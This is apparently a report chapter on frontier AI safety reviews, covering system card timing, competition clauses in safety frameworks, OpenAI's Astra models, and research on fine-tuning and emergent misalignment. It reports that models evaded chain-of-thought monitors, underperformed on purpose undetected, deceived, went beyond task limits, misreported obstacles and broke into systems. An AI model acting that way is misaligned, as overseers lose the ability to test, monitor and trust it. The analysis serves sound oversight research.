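Developers have sometimes published system cards weeks or months after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its card on 8 August, 87 days later. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro public on 25 March 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card on 20 August, 42 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

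When a card comes out late, customers have to choose the model and outside researchers have to judge its risks without seeing the test results. The developer may still have run the tests before release. For Grok 4 the delay was six weeks, the same as the half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway.

OpenAI published system cards for its main releases in the autumn of 2026 on the day of each release. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, when the model went on sale. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a failure to publish is now easy to prove in court.

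A system card can be published on time and still need correcting. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records several revisions after the release on 3 September. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected medical test scores that had come from a misconfigured evaluation. Publishing corrections is good practice, but anyone who read the card on release day, as most journalists do, saw the wrong medical scores and a weaker warning.

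### Rules that depend on rivals

Each frontier developer writes its own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a High-capability model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

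A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use. The company's top management can accept or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company can veto it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and complaints that OpenAI no longer required tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation.

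The last condition limits how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 4. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 4, but no further unless the rival also weakened its own. That is less drastic than the 2013 model of an AI race, in which two evenly matched teams take no precautions. But the least careful major developer still determines how low everyone else may go. The condition about overall risk offers little protection, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may seem to add little risk.

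Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained a provision similar to OpenAI's in 2024, in a footnote. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. xAI's August 2025 rules set a loose numerical limit, allowing the release of a model that is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

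The safety rules of three leading developers therefore take competition into account. This is better evidence of competition's influence than any estimate of testing time, because it comes from the companies themselves. It doesn't show how often they have relaxed a safeguard because of a rival. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any adjustment, outsiders could count how often it makes one.

Laws can limit how far a company relaxes its rules, since a rival's bad behaviour doesn't cancel a legal duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it meets the legal requirements of California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework covers what the company chooses to do beyond those requirements. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety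 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### A pause, a release and a cancellation

OpenAI was rewriting those rules because of two events in the summer of 2026. Its agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, and early results suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both as signs of growing risk. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. It also put off its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

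*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Under the simplest version of the racing argument, a developer that expects to lose ground by pausing would not pause. OpenAI did, but only for two weeks and after an embarrassing break-in.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company's rules allow a Critical model to be released if it has stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are strong enough.

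The safeguards had improved in some respects. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for the previous model. The share of attempts that succeeded fell to about one eighteenth of what it had been.

GPT-6 Astra was harder to check in other respects. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra had more control over what it wrote there than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. This weakens every other result in the review, since a model that can hide an ability can appear to lack it when tested.

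#### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The qualities that make an agent useful on long tasks can also make it dangerous when it ignores the limits of the task.

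OpenAI's cancellation of a more capable model is the strongest case so far of a review stopping a launch. The model was nearly ready, and OpenAI dropped it in a month when the company was releasing products at what Gangwar calls "breakneck speed". The cancellation became public when the Wall Street Journal reported it, and OpenAI then confirmed the report. Other companies may have dropped models for similar reasons without anyone finding out.

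The cancellation caused a modest delay. OpenAI gave SecureBio a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, four weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and released it on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned. The decision to cancel would have been easier than it looked if GPT-6.2 was already in training at the time.

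It is less clear how much better the replacement was. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and evaded the monitors better in some tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly, but argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

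OpenAI's release standard seems to have been close to "about as well behaved as the last model". This can stop an unusually bad model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It helps much less when behaviour declines slowly over several releases, or when the earlier model was already unsafe. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of deception on a private test, would be harder to weaken gradually.

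#### Review before internal use

Much of the review now takes place long before release. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it, and then spent a period under restrictions before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments cut off from the internet, and monitoring automatically halts the work if a model gets online. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

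These earlier checks make the length of final testing a poorer measure of safety work. A company could halve that period and still do more testing overall if it tested more at earlier stages.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It would like these documents to become "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration.

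In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to American models, which led Anthropic to suspend Mythos and Fable. This was a decision about who could use finished models, which is different from a developer finding that a model had failed its tests.

### Outside testers

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a firm that studies deceptive behaviour in models. OpenAI decides which versions outside testers receive and how long they have. SecureBio chose its own methods and had access to versions without the usual safeguards, which it needed to find the weakness in refusals.

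On 16 November, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced a closer arrangement with outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site inside the company, under rules that cover interviews with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. The arrangement came too late to affect the GPT-6.2 review much. Its value will depend on whether the assessors can publish a finding that embarrasses OpenAI in time for customers to act on it.

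Some of the most informative results have appeared only after release. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (2026) described a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The report came 89 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale and 14 days after GPT-6.2 Astra did.

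*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, so a member of the public could not expect the same success against a real company.

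OpenAI had already rated both models Critical before releasing them, and the test result supports that rating. The result also makes the safeguards more important, because only they keep customers from using this ability, and the test did not measure them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Organisations could have started earlier if the institute had published its results before the launch.

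### Ratings, a resignation and a lawsuit

The best-known independent rating is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind received C. The other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, were in the D range.

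Those grades predate all the 2026 releases described here. They depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had, and one that tests carefully in private may do badly. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, is a prominent critic of the companies it rates. The index is useful for comparing how open the companies are, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether a particular model received enough testing.

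People who work on the reviews know more than outsiders, but they seldom speak publicly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson was close to the evidence, so the criticism carries weight, but calling the culture broken doesn't show that the company skipped a particular test.

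Courts can demand records of safety testing that no system card contains. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If the case goes to trial, the company may have to produce the original test plan, the revised one and the messages explaining the change. Those documents would show directly whether a rival's schedule had shortened the review.

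### Competition or better tools

| Model | Release | Known testing time | Safety document | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | At release | OpenAI, Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One week, allegedly | 87 days later | Raine complaint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, experimental | Not published | About three weeks later | Google |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some testers | At release | Financial Times |
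| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Not published | 42 days later | xAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Not published | At release, later corrected | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled 28 September 2026 | Not published | Not released | Ray |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 days for one outside tester | At release | SecureBio |

Testing periods seem to have shortened between 2023 and 2025, and documents came late in 2024 and 2025. The decline wasn't steady, because in 2026 OpenAI published its documents on time, gave at least one tester 18 days and cancelled a model. Pressure from rivals was no weaker that year, so competition can't be the only thing that determines how much review a model gets. New laws, a security failure and more dangerous models all created pressure for more review.

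The cancellation rules out the strongest form of the racing argument, that no developer will hold back a competitive model. A weaker form could still be true, in which developers stop the worst models but test the rest less than they would without rivals. Every frontier developer has had rivals throughout this period, so there is no example of how long a company would test without them.

Better records could still help to separate the explanations for shorter testing:

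| What to record | If better tools explain it | If competition explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing time just after a rival's launch | Same as at other times | Shorter |
| Serious faults found only after release | No more common than before | More common |
| Staff hours and computing spent on tests | Steady or rising | Falling as a share of development |
| Launch date when testers find a new fault | Moves | Usually stays the same |

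Developers would need to record when each stage of testing began and ended, which faults the testers found and what happened to every release candidate, including rejected ones. Models that a company builds only for its own staff would be a useful comparison because they have no launch date. If the company tests them longer than similar models it sells, the launch schedule is a likely reason. OpenAI alone would add about 19 releases a year at its autumn pace, so a few large developers could supply enough cases within two years. The embedded assessors are well placed to collect these records, if their agreements let them publish.

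## Whether specialised models are easier to review and control

Reviewers of a general-purpose model have to anticipate uses that nobody has thought of yet. A system that does one job should be much easier to check, and some researchers see this as a reason to build many narrow systems instead of a few general ones.

### The case for narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of services, which he called "comprehensive AI services", could give people what they want from advanced AI. One system might translate and another plan a robot's movements, and none would need to be an agent with broad goals of its own.

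Engineers could test each component separately, then test the assembled system, and reuse the components that proved reliable. They could also limit what information a component receives and retains, and how much computing it uses. Independent systems could check one another's work. Drexler expected that optimising a component for a bounded task would remove whatever the task didn't need, leaving no spare capacity for planning something like world domination.

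Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would prohibit systems that score highly on all three. DeepMind's AlphaGo is extremely capable but easy to manage because it only plays Go. For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

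An error rate is much easier to estimate for a narrow system. Suppose a model sorts insurance forms, and testers find no serious errors in 3,000 forms chosen at random from those it will handle. They can then be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%. They can't do the same for a general-purpose model, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything its users will ask.

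Aguirre compares narrow systems to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but under its user's control, and general autonomous systems to a pet tiger.

### Why most specialised models aren't narrow

The argument fits some systems very well. A decision tree that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital may make mistakes, but it can't do other tasks, such as writing malware. The argument fits most specialised language models less well, because they start from a general-purpose model. Thomson Reuters' legal model, for example, can still write code.

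A company can restrict the product around such a model. The product might let lawyers upload a contract and receive comments, with no open chat box and no access to other software. That makes the intended uses easier to list and test. But the model keeps its other abilities, and anyone who gets past the interface or obtains a copy of the model can use them.

Drexler argued that a component could have broad knowledge and still be safe, and that this knowledge could improve a narrow service such as translation. He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. His case depends on keeping each system to its task, which is hard to guarantee when the system is a language model that can follow almost any instruction.

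A company building on someone else's model would save a lot of work if it could rely on the original developer's safety tests. Whether it can rely on them depends on how much its own training changes the model.

### How ordinary training can weaken safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues provided early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. Then they gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the responses. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst grade.

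| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful worked against their training to refuse. Both models are now old, and the data wasn't specific to any field.

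Tests of medical models have given mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they came from. The 8-billion-parameter medical model scored 4.50 for safety, down from 5.60 for its general model, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 4.85, down from 6.40.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) made a broader comparison of 14 medical models and their general counterparts. They put the models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Medical training made no significant difference to safety overall, though some models improved and others got worse.

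*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) also found a modest effect, across 216 training runs. Three small models received further training in health care, law or finance. Among those with earlier safety training, the share of harmful requests they didn't refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after health-care training. Mixing general safety examples into the training data, a common precaution, raised the share by a further 9.6 points on average.

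Paramkusham also found that the scoring software had missed refusals containing curly apostrophes, which made one model look several times more dangerous than it was. A hospital that repeats its base model's safety tests therefore needs to read some of the answers as well as the final score.

These studies used different models, data and tests, so they don't give a reliable figure for the average loss of safety. But a builder can't tell in advance whether its own model will be one of the bad cases. Paramkusham's advice to test again after every adaptation seems right, even when the training data look harmless.

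### Changes outside the trained field

Training a model on bad examples in one field can also change how it behaves in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in February 2025 and published a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, compared with none before. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

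The broad effect did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A model that learns to deceive programmers may be learning something more general about how to treat people.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to replicate the result on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They point out that the original team chose its main questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

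GPT-4o again became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were the only open models that became misaligned in both of their training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be more susceptible (correlation 0.67).

The newest replication, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers more kinds of training data and more kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It left out test questions from the field each model had trained on. For each behaviour, it measured:

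shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the share of deceptive answers rises from 10% to 40%, for example, the shift is 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. A shift of 1 would mean that every answer had become deceptive.

| | Betley and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein | Domingues and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main training data | Insecure code | Insecure code | 13 datasets |
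| Largest open model | 32 billion parameters | 671 billion | 70 billion |
| Test | 8 main questions | 240 unfinished sentences | 3,202 items |
| Result | 20% misaligned answers in GPT-4o | Consistent in 2 of 12 open models | Average shift from 0.001 to 0.565 |
| Link with size | Stronger in more capable models | Yes | No clear link |

Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift in the newest study, at 0.565. It also lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method applied to only part of its unusual internal design. Its result may not hold under more thorough training.

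The disagreement about size may be smaller than it looks, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion.

The effect of fine-tuning on misalignment also depends on the subject of the training data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Dickson in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised misalignment in nine open models only from 0.07% to 0.68%. Harmful advice seems to have a much stronger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside the trained field, respectively.

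Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is a practical way to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In five of seven cases, they could stop early enough to avoid detectable misalignment and still keep at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had earlier concluded from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple solution. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, but they counted a copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference, which could miss a small problem.

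A single safety score can miss problems too. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A bank may care more about deception than abusive language, so it needs separate results for each.

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately filled the training data with bad examples. A law firm training a model on sound judgments faces much less risk. The more realistic danger is that a company trains a model on faulty material it hasn't noticed, such as a large archive of insecure code. It is unclear how much of that material is enough to cause problems.

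### Specialised versions as a way to control access

Frontier developers also make specialised versions so that they can give powerful abilities to some customers and withhold them from others.

| Model | What the developer changed | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Further training, with fewer refusals of security work | Vetted security specialists |
| GPT-Rosalind | Further training for biology and drug discovery | Eligible organisations |
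| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Different safeguards from Claude Fable 5.2, on the same model | Approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattack material removed from training | Anyone |

GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April 2026, helps defenders with tasks that an ordinary model might refuse, such as analysing a suspicious program without its source code. This makes it more dangerous than an ordinary model, and its safety depends on knowing who is using it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that a more permissive model needs tighter controls on its use. The company may also limit arrangements in which it keeps no record of customers' requests, because it couldn't then see what they were doing.

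Two days later OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, at first only to approved business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires customers to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* describes the restrictions as a direct response to the risk that someone could use such a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. In September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

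Anthropic gets a similar result without training a separate specialist. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can test the model's abilities once but has to test each set of safeguards separately. It also has to vet applicants well, because a stolen or shared Mythos account would bypass Fable's protections.

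Moonshot couldn't use this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's parameters, and a developer can't check who runs a downloaded copy. Instead, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot's customers want.

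### Biology models and their safeguards

Some biology models are much narrower than GPT-Rosalind. They learn from DNA or protein sequences and can't hold a conversation or write software. But a model that helps design useful proteins might also help design harmful ones, so a narrow model isn't necessarily low-risk.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had safeguards. One model with safeguards is Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model that the Arc Institute, a California research organisation, released in 2025. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, this still gives some protection after people download the model, but the developers can't control how others train it further.

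GPT-Rosalind is better protected because it runs on OpenAI's systems, where the company can vet customers and withdraw access. Outsiders have few ways to check how well this works. OpenAI does not disclose the model's parameters or detailed error analyses, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

### Who has to review a modified model

OpenAI controls both GPT-Rosalind and the model it came from, so it is clear who should review them. Responsibility is less clear when a company trains another firm's open-weight model. Under the European Union's AI Act, it depends on whether the model is general-purpose and how much the company changes it.

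The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations applies only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Training the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22 times the threshold. But Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, so it probably falls outside the rules for general-purpose models.

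A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the legal provider of the new version. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that this happens when:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original

If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model is in the systemic-risk class.

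Suppose a medical-software company in France continues pretraining Kimi K2.5 on 1 trillion tokens of medical text. With 32 billion active parameters, that takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.9 × 10²³ operations. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the company would become a provider if it used a third of that, or 1.9 × 10²⁴. It has used a tenth of that threshold. The table compares this with other cases.

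| Further training of Kimi K2.5 | Operations | Threshold | Does the company become the provider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 12 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 1 trillion tokens, if nobody could estimate the original compute | 1.9 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

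The last row shows that a company can take on more duties by choosing a base model whose developer publishes less. The first row is a bigger problem for safety. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples, and training on a set that size takes less than a millionth of the threshold compute for Kimi K2.5. Compute is a reasonable measure of the work that went into a modification, but it is a poor measure of how much the modification changed the model's behaviour.

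Even a company that crosses the threshold may not have to test its safeguards. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modified model, these duties cover only the modification. The stricter duties for systemic risk wouldn't normally apply, because Kimi K2.5's pretraining used less compute than the threshold for those duties.

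The French company would still have duties under other laws. If it sells the model as a diagnostic tool, for example, it has to meet the EU's rules on medical devices. Those rules cover the finished product and its intended use, which fits the argument for narrow systems, but they may not cover the model's other capabilities as closely.

Liability gives the company another reason to test. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that further training might break the legal link between the original developer and any harm, and that it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under US law. The EU's new product-liability rules are clearer, because they treat a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its manufacturer. If the French company's medical training had weakened the model's safeguards, it couldn't assume that Moonshot would pay for any resulting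 harm.

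## How the race changed cooperation between developers

In 2020 a company that built a record-breaking model usually explained how it had done so. In their paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave the model's size, its sources of training data and the settings for all eight models they trained. OpenAI did not release the parameters, but the paper contained enough detail for other groups to build something similar. Meta did so in 2022 with OPT-175B and also published its engineers' logbook.

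BLOOM, finished that July, was a much broader collaboration. More than 1,000 researchers worked on it through BigScience, a year-long workshop led by the company Hugging Face, and France supplied about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. The model had 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens. Training took roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about a quarter more than GPT-3, so a public project could still match the scale of a leading company's model from two years earlier.

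Eight months after BLOOM, OpenAI released GPT-4 and cited competition as well as safety for withholding most of what it had published about GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | BLOOM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and training compute | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Sources of training data | Listed, with proportions | Listed, and much of the data released | Withheld |
| Downloadable parameters | No | Yes | No |
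| Account of risks | Part of the paper | Part of the paper | System card of about 60 pages |

OpenAI now disclosed less about how it had built the model and more about its risks. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake, because it made no sense to give away something that would become extremely powerful. Since competition and safety were both reasons for secrecy, outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

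Other restrictions followed. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one reason. Outside researchers lost a way to check how the model had reached its answers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the index's questions had also changed.

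### Open weights as a competitive move

Developers of open-weight models share much more than OpenAI does, but usually less than BigScience did. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's parameters and a technical report, but not the training data. That was enough for Cursor to build a product on the model.

Giving a model away can also be good business. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that Meta could release its Llama models freely because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. A free model also puts pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to theirs. Alibaba had a similar incentive when it openly released its best model while competing with Moonshot and Z.ai.

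In July 2026 a group of companies published a letter that defended open models and described learning from and improving existing technology as a long tradition. Anthropic did not sign it (Willison, 2026), and three days later published its own statement objecting to competitors that train on its models' answers without permission. In February it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The two sides disagree about when learning from a rival becomes copying.

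### Disputes over unpublished research

Scientists now face a similar problem when they use a developer's model for unpublished work, because the developer may be looking for the same discovery.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says the prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

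The proof is correct, so the dispute is only about credit. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down even without an outside force, which OpenAI's solution had needed.

Anthropic also faced a complaint the same month, after announcing that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

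An independent auditor could test part of each company's defence by checking its access logs and the dates of its training data. The logs would not show whether an employee had heard about a promising method at a conference, and Buckmaster's complaint is closer to that. Until someone can check these things, a researcher with a valuable idea has good reason to keep it out of a commercial model, even if both companies are telling the truth.

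### Cooperation on safety

Developers have found it easier to share information about dangers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A company that learns of a new way around its safeguards can warn the others without revealing how it trains its models. The forum can't make a member delay a release, and its six members were all American companies.

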